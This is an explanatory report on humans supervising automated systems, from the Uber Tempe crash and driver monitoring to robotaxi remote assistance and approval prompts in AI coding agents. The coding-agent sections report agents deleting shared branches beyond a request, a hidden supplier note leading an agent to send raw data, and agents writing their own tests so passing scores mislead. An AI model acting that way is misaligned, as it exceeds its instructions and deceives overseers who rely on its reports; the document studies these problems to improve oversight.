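The formula for the best cut-off shows that this need not be laziness. Suppose a driver has a d′ of 3 and regards a missed hazard as 1,000 times as serious as a needless intervention. If the car mishandles one situation in 1,000, the best cut-off is 1.5 and the driver catches 93 per cent of its mistakes. If engineers make the car 100 times more reliable, the best cut-off rises to about 3 and the driver catches only 49 per cent. The car is still safer overall, because uncaught mistakes fall from about 7 to about 0.5 per 100,000 situations.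 But an engineer who assumed that drivers would still catch 93 per cent would greatly underestimate the number of uncaught mistakes.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk, but street lamps lit the road. The test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

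| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassified it as an unknown, stationary object | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassified it as a bicycle, still outside the path | Looked down |
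| 1.5 | 44 | Detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round it | Looked down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Detected a bicycle in its path and began a one-second delay | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengaged when the operator steered | Began steering left |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions every time it changed the classification, so it had no record that she was moving across the road. It predicted that a bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently tracked them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

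Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, the software delayed braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator during this second. Afterwards, it braked as hard as Uber allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

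At the start of the delay, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The police found that it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in about 21 metres if the brakes acted instantly. Because brakes take time to act, immediate braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact much slower.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

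### What Uber left to the operator

Uber instructed operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, watch the road and the software's behaviour, and report unusual events on a tablet. They were supposed to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. An operator therefore had to judge whether the car would handle a hazard by itself. The tablet was little help with this because it showed the route and the car's movement along it, and the NTSB describes no display of what the software had detected.

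About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took control three seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging. In the emergency, the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The design depended on the operator noticing the pedestrian without help. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid her or reduce the impact.

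But Vasquez was inattentive. Her phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The second employee could have spotted a hazard and would probably have discouraged the driver from watching television. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from cameras facing the operators, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore had evidence before the crash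 that real operators did not behave as its design required.

### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, but not Uber. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that they charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

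*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines media coverage of several accidents with automated systems and names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. A summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, adds that this protects the technological system at the operator's expense and can happen by accident or by design.

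Elish's term fits the Tempe crash only partly. Vasquez broke a clear rule, and following it would probably have prevented the death. She also had more authority than the users of Woods's computer consultant, because she could have taken control at once by touching the brake. But her conviction did not cover the delay during which the system gave no alert, the disabled emergency braking or the removal of the second employee. The term draws attention to such decisions but does not settle how to divide responsibility between the people who made them and the operator.

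### Drivers who watched and still crashed

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether a driver only has to keep looking at the road, as Tempe might suggest. Their participants were 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. For half an hour, each sat in a car that drove itself almost perfectly, following another car around a test track at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved to reveal a stationary obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car.

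| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Did the car brake? | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief request to supervise | None | Yes | None |
| 16 | Two-page manual on their role and the car's limits | For looking away | No | 5 |
| 30 | Half an hour of training on the same subjects, with videos | For looking away | No | 7 |
| 30 | The same training | For looking away or taking hands off the wheel | No | 9 |

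In the first group, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The reminders greatly improved attention to the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers in the other groups (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle. Sixteen of those 21 had learned in training that the car would not detect objects on the road.

Most of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act or realised too late that it would not. One began to think about steering but stopped "because I thought the car would steer away from the bag". The car had driven well for half an hour, and this apparently influenced the drivers' expectations more than their training did.

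*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the recordings of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. However, drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just failed to act has a reason to say they trusted the car. Requiring hands on the wheel made no measurable difference, although groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

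Gaze was still associated with crashing. Among trained drivers, 38 per cent of those who crashed looked away during the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road earlier in the drive. A camera could therefore identify some drivers at risk, but it would miss an attentive driver who wrongly expected the car to brake.

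The setting was artificial, with researchers in the car and no other traffic. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so the experiment does not show how many of the crashes resulted from the automation. In a driving simulator study that did make this comparison, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers started to respond to hazards later when supervising the automation than when driving themselves, and had less time left before a collision.

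### The car's image of its driver

Hollnagel and Lind thought a machine could in principle form its own image of its operator. Driver monitoring does this in a limited way. A sensor in the steering system measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and the software infers whether the driver's hands are on it. A camera measures the direction of the head or eyes and how long the eyelids stay closed, and the software uses these measurements to infer distraction or drowsiness. The car updates this image throughout the journey and warns the driver when the image no longer matches the driver its designers assumed.

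These inferences can be wrong. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel during a phone call, after which the car beeped and prompted the driver to take over. Another found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system. Drivers can also learn to nudge the wheel while paying no attention to the road, so, as with the photocopier's sensors, the same input can come from people in very different states of mind.

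Warnings usually become more insistent if the driver does not respond. In the Volvo experiment's last group, a message appeared after five seconds without hands on the wheel, and a sound followed after ten. Looking away for 3.4 seconds set off a message with a sound, and after 15 seconds the display showed a message that the automation had switched off. Switching off may teach a careless driver to pay attention, but it would be dangerous if the driver were asleep, so a car also needs a way to slow down or stop safely.

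A researcher in the back seat watched the driver on video and triggered these warnings by hand. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a person applies the rules, not how well a camera and software would apply them. It also suggests that a perfect camera would not have prevented all the crashes.

Legal limits have been much looser. Pipkorn and colleagues describe European rules that required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and added a sound after 30 seconds, while most US states did not specifically prohibit hands-off driving. A newer United Nations regulation, in force since 2024, requires such assistance systems to monitor the driver's gaze as well.

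If Uber's car had used the experiment's 3.4-second limit, a warning would have sounded about 2.6 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez would have had to brake fully just over a second before impact to stop in time, leaving her about a second and a half to look up, understand the situation and react. Such warnings would probably have helped more if they had interrupted her earlier glances or alerted a supervisor. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that did both, put a second employee back in each car and allowed the software to brake immediately in an emergency.

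### Sleeping drivers and open investigations

Evidence from public roads shows that some drivers defeat this monitoring. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to make sure drivers paid attention when using Autopilot. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that in September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked for action on misuse of Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving system. He cited 43 videos collected by NBC News that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Tesla says both systems require a fully attentive driver.

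Some owners had covered the cabin camera with a folded banknote or worn sunglasses to hide their eyes, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news report on the letter. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that told drowsy drivers to stay attentive while using Full Self-Driving, because drivers might take it as a suggestion to turn the system on. The videos show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often, because people are unlikely to post videos of drivers who responded to a warning.

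On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If it was, the car's roadblock detection and driver monitoring both need explaining.

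The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has two investigations into problems that drivers may have to catch. In October 2025 it began examining 2.9 million Teslas after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes with Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 it escalated another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether the system detects when glare or dust is obscuring its cameras and warns the driver. Digital Trends reports that nine crashes, one of them fatal, led to the escalation. Drivers who get no warning may not know that the cameras are obscured, especially if the road looks clear to them. Monitoring the driver does not solve this, because it does not tell the driver what the car has missed.

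### What crash rates leave out

Manufacturers cite crash rates as evidence that supervised systems are safe. For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one for every 1.29 million in Teslas driven without it and about one for every 0.7 million among all US vehicles. At face value, driving with Autopilot was about ten times as safe as the national average.

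But Tesla mainly counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure included many milder ones. If one in five of those national crashes set off an airbag, the comparable rate would be one for every 3.5 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from tenfold to twofold. The comparison also favours Autopilot because drivers used it mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and because Teslas are newer than the average car.

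It can also be difficult to decide which crashes to attribute to the automation. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports a case in which the driver had overridden the system. Anyone compiling crash rates needs a rule for such cases, because a driver may override the system by accident or to correct the system's mistake. Tesla's rule was to include a crash if Autopilot had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact.

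Even a fair comparison of crash rates would measure the driver and the car together. A low crash rate could mean that drivers catch most of the system's mistakes, or that the system makes few. To find out which, a regulator would need to know how often the car would have crashed if the driver had not intervened, and how often the driver intervened in time. Without that information, a low crash rate is not a good reason for a manufacturer to relax its monitoring of drivers.

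## How many machines one person can supervise

The driver of an automated car supervises one machine, but companies that operate drones and robotaxis want one employee to supervise many, and some people now run several AI agents at once. To work out how many machines one person can supervise, engineers have modelled the operator as a server with a queue, like a shop's only cashier, who serves one customer at a time while the others wait.

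### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), started from the way a robot's performance declines once its user stops paying attention. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to get it working properly again. One robot takes up a share IT ÷ (NT + IT) of the user's time. The number of identical robots the user can keep going, called fan-out (FO), is therefore:

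FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1

If a machine runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or 6. The operator spends 2 minutes on each machine in turn and finishes with the sixth just as the first needs attention again.

Designers can try to raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a change to one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the user gained nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but this rarely makes it more useful.

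### When requests overlap

In that example the operator never rests and no two machines ever need help at the same moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for the operator (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each machine waits for 2 minutes on average, fan-out drops from 6 to 10/(2 + 2) + 1, or 3.5.

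Unlike the original formula, the revised one counts the time a machine spends waiting for help. A waiting machine does not use the operator's time, because the operator is busy with another one, but it performs badly while it waits. The revised formula therefore gives the number of machines at which, on average, one is either receiving help or waiting for it.

Waiting time also grows with the number of machines, so a designer cannot treat it as a constant. The standard queuing model of a mechanic who looks after several machines shows how quickly it grows. In the table, the averages are still 10 and 2 minutes, but both times vary randomly.

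| Machines | Operator busy | Average wait | Machines needing help, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 min | 0.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 min | 1.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 min | 1.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 min | 2.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 min | 3.4 |

The original formula allows six machines, but with six, two are out of order at any moment. The limit under the revised standard is four. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, the operator passes that level with the fifth machine.

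Even the figures in the table are too high, because they leave out the time an operator needs to regain situation awareness by finding out what a machine has been doing. If that adds a minute each time, the original formula gives 10/3 + 1, or 4.3 machines instead of 6. Cummings and Mitchell counted this time as part of interaction time but could not measure it separately, because their software recorded when someone selected an aircraft but not when they understood its situation.

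The machines are also assumed to be alike and to fail independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007) made the same simplification in their work on robot teams. Switching from a drone to a delivery robot takes longer than switching between two drones, because the operator has to recall different rules and read a different display. A storm or a lost radio link can also stop many machines at once, even if each one rarely fails by itself.

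### Twelve people with four aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four uncrewed aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft followed planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with thirteen.

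Three people used each of four displays. The first listed the schedule in a table and the second drew it as coloured timelines. The third also recommended ways to avoid busy periods. The fourth had timelines without recommendations, but the aircraft armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Operators took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with a problem once they had selected the aircraft. Aircraft that had to queue waited 35 seconds on average. But when an operator failed to notice a problem, and was not busy with anything else, the delay averaged 263.7 seconds. Such lapses accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. The cashier model leaves out these lapses because a cashier can see every customer.

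Including the waiting times lowered the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The 36 per cent reduction was for the aircraft that fired automatically, so a high level of automation did not remove the problem. The recommendations seem to have made things worse, because operators who received them kept adjusting the schedule to avoid future busy periods and lost track of aircraft that already needed help. With only three people per display, one unusual participant could change the result considerably.

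The experiment was a limited test of the formulas because every participant controlled four aircraft, so it could not show how performance would have changed with three or six. The revised formula reflected the difficulties of the group that received recommendations, while the original did not. Cummings and Mitchell presented even the revised figure as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. In earlier simulations they cite, people controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending partly on how automated the aircraft were.

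Researchers can also observe capacity directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggested adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, or giving people more robots than they can use and counting how many are working properly at any time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured fan-out and how long robots stayed active, then used the equation to calculate interaction effort. Designers can use the result to compare interfaces even though much of the effort is thinking, which nobody can time. But a value calculated from the equation cannot be independent evidence for it.

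### Three kinds of load

Two operators who are busy for the same share of a shift may have very different jobs. Neerincx (2003), in *Cognitive task load analysis*, therefore combined the time occupied with two other measures. One is the level of processing, for which he used Rasmussen's skills, rules and knowledge. The other is how often the person has to switch between tasks with different goals, such as restarting a ship's engine and fighting a fire on deck. He identified four problems:

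| Problem | Time occupied | Level of processing | Task switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underload | Low | Low | Low |
| Loss of vigilance | High | Low | Low |
| Cognitive lock-up | High | Any | High |
| Overload | High | High | High |

Cognitive lock-up is a reluctance to leave the current task, even for a more important one. The term fits the operators who kept improving their schedules while an aircraft needed help. Overload can occur at any moment, but underload develops only after a longer period of work.

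In a realistic simulator of a Dutch navy frigate's control centre, performance fell substantially in this model's problem areas. The model does not convert load into a number of machines, and researchers have to find the limits again for each kind of work. It helps with planning staff numbers mainly because it starts from scenarios instead of averages. For a new frigate, analysts wrote roughly 40 scenarios and studied two in detail: a fire in the galley while a small crew was in harbour, and severe damage in wartime. They could look for moments when one person would have too much to do, which an average over a quiet month would hide.

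### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when its software cannot determine how to proceed, so it sends a request to an employee in a remote centre. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies operating automated vehicles in the United States what these employees do. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, which the truck acts on only if it can do so safely. The other companies described similar arrangements, although Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

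Zoox's staff can see what the car has detected and its planned actions, which the tablet in Uber's test car did not show. Motional's staff can see the car's surroundings but not its cabin. The car sends them a proposed plan, and they can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's letter describes tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

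Waymo sends each car's request for help to any qualified staff member who is free, rather than assigning staff to watch particular cars. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the car often resolves its question before the answer arrives. As long as the car's software detects the problem, nobody has to notice that the car needs help, so this arrangement avoids the longest delays in the aircraft experiment.

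Few companies disclose how many vehicles each person supports. WeRide (2026), a Chinese company, told investors that its ratio had gone from one person for 10 vehicles in 2024 to one for 40 by March 2026, making labour costs "marginal". Waymo reported about 70 people on duty worldwide for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, but not every car is on the road at once, and Waymo keeps its actual ratio confidential.

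*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate the cars' neglect time. A ratio of one staff member to 40 cars implies only that, if the staff are keeping up, a car runs on its own for at least 39 times as long as an exchange lasts, or about 20 minutes for a 30-second exchange.

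Each person can support more cars when a large group shares the requests. Suppose 70 people share the requests and are each busy 71 per cent of the time. If requests arrive independently, queuing theory predicts that fewer than one request in 100 will have to wait. If a single operator were equally busy, about 71 in 100 would have to wait.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) explained to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for it before proceeding. This had worked before the power cut because the answer usually came promptly.

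Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They coped for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. Some of these had other causes, such as congestion, and in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually continued by itself.

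A made-up example shows how a well-staffed centre can fail in this way. Suppose that a centre has 70 staff and 3,000 cars, that each car sends one request an hour, and that each request takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 of the staff are busy. If 829 of the cars then start sending a request every five minutes, the centre needs about 100 people. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that new requests slow to the rate the staff can handle. The average wait is then about 2.4 minutes, and roughly 300 of the 829 cars are standing still.

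Stationary cars can also create more work. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case.

SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

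Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information so that they send fewer requests. This should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood could prompt different requests. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Zoox takes a more general precaution: it monitors how busy its staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre.

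### People who run several AI agents

Someone supervising several AI agents, like someone supervising robotaxis, divides their attention among machines that work alone for a while and then need help, but the agents' tasks often differ more from one another. One agent may be fixing a program while another drafts a contract, and checking either properly requires reasoning from knowledge. By Neerincx's measures, this work is demanding even if the person is not busy all the time.

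Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, reports that "meta work" rose from 10 to 22 per cent of agent sessions in six months at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Meta work includes managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. The figure counts sessions, not hours of people's time, so it does not give an interaction time. Neely also cautions that one company's data are a weak basis for a general rule, and that some of the company's measurements count a person who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck.

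The fan-out formula suggests why more capable agents may not let one person supervise many more of them. An agent that works for an hour may produce an hour's worth of code to check, whereas a robotaxi that drives without trouble for an hour leaves nothing to read. Suppose that checking takes one minute for every five minutes of the agent's work. Interaction time is then a fifth of neglect time, so fan-out is 5 + 1, or 6, whether the agent runs for ten minutes or ten hours. To supervise 20 agents, a person would have to check each hour's work in about three minutes. People can do that if they check only samples or rely on tests for most of the checking. Otherwise they are probably approving work they have not read, a habit that researchers on AI agents call approval fatigue.

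### Errors that do not stop the machine

All these calculations depend on knowing when a machine's performance has become unacceptable. This is easy when a robot has stopped in front of a tree. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that it is harder when a robot is moving quickly towards its target but heading into a dead end, because its speed looks excellent even though it will have to turn back. Similarly, an AI agent that has misunderstood its task may produce plausible work for hours.

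Olsen and Goodrich considered measuring neglect time as the time until the user next steps in, but this measure depends on how much the user trusts the agent. If users trust an agent more and check it less often, its measured neglect time and the calculated fan-out both rise, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. A company could then conclude that its staff can handle more agents when the staff are only checking each agent less often.

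Checking for mistakes can greatly reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. Suppose an agent asks a question every 30 minutes and the answer takes 3 minutes. If the person only answers questions, they can supervise 30/3 + 1, or 11 agents. If they also spend 6 minutes looking for mistakes each time, the number falls to 30/9 + 1, or about four. Even with these checks, if an agent makes a mistake it doesn't report about once an hour, the first one in any half-hour goes undetected for about 16 minutes on average, assuming every check finds it.

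Remote assistance can also fail silently. Markey's office describes an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Because the car received an answer to its request and continued driving, a company that measured only response times and stopped cars would have counted this as a success.

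Cummings and Mitchell could measure how long problems went unnoticed because their simulation recorded when each aircraft began to need attention. An employer could similarly plant known errors in agents' work and measure how many its staff find, and how quickly, as the number of agents per person increases. The planted errors would have to resemble the agents' real mistakes, including some that nobody has yet caught.

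## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks on a developer's computer. Given a request such as "fix the login page", it reads and edits the project's files, runs commands, looks at the results and continues until the task appears finished. Coding agents often stop and ask for approval before they act, because checking the finished work is too late if the agent has already deleted a database or published a password.

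Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. It displayed the proposed action, and the developer could approve it, refuse it or allow similar actions from then on. This protects developers only if they read every request as carefully as the first, understand what the action will do and remember the plan well enough to tell whether the action fits it.

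Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from 2026, gives examples of actions that a user reviewing approval prompts would have to catch. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of the code, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Both commands are routine, so only a person who remembered the request and what they had meant by it could see that the agent was going too far.

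### Ninety-seven per cent approved

According to the engineering post, users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August 2026. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The same users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

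Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. In June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, found that 80 involved users who had approved everything in advance.

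To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it caused no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

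The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. Some of the drop may also occur because people who click quickly see more prompts and are therefore more likely to reach 50. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts with an automated check. But even developers four times as attentive as these testers would miss almost half of the dangerous commands.

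### When the command looks harmless

A user who reads a prompt carefully can still lack the information to judge the request. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

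Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from agents doing office work, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
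| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The signal detection measure d′, which reflects how well people told unsafe requests from safe ones, rises from about 1.3 with the first prompt to 1.8 with the last, so better information improved people's judgment as well as making them more cautious. The advantage of the last prompt over the full log could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also had far more reason to be suspicious than a developer does. The last prompt took 17 seconds longer to answer than the first, which adds up to 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts.

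### How experienced developers keep up

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

The developers put in most of their effort before and after a run. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, worked out a plan with it and later reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. A developer who has not been watching is badly placed to judge a command that comes up for approval halfway through a run.

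The developers took four shortcuts when reviewing the results. One was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. A developer who read only the plan and the final result said, "I don't care what it does in between."

Another approach was to accept passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Those results were only as reliable as the tests, which the agent had sometimes written itself. *Building to the Test* (2026) points out that if an agent can run the checker while it works, a passing score does not mean the agent built what the user asked for.

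Developers also skimmed summaries, file lists and function names for anything odd, and they trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard this as a sign of automation bias. Review can therefore be weakest where the developer most needs help.

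The researchers describe these shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read, which seems fair. Some developers still read every line of important code. Interviews with 17 enthusiastic users can't show how common each shortcut is or how many errors it lets through. Agents also now take on much longer tasks than they did in mid-2025.

A larger survey suggests that care in reviewing code does not carry over to permission prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, recruited mainly through social media and a paid research platform. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because a command can leak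 a password or delete a file without leaving a trace in the code.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Seventy per cent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These self-reports do not show what caused what, but they give little support to the idea that more warnings would make people read the prompts.

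Some of the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. A tool that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as evidence of what the user prefers.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", so people's oversight gets worse the longer they do the job. Agents produce more than a person can follow, and the person starts approving passively. People who no longer do the work themselves then lose the knowledge and critical habits they need to judge it, as Bainbridge had feared for plant operators. Passi also worked with Dhanorkar on the interviews.

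Approval prompts in AI coding agents can create a feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and companies evaluate agents partly by how users respond. If a company counts approvals as successes, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People then scrutinise the agent even less, and their approvals become an even less reliable measure of its work.

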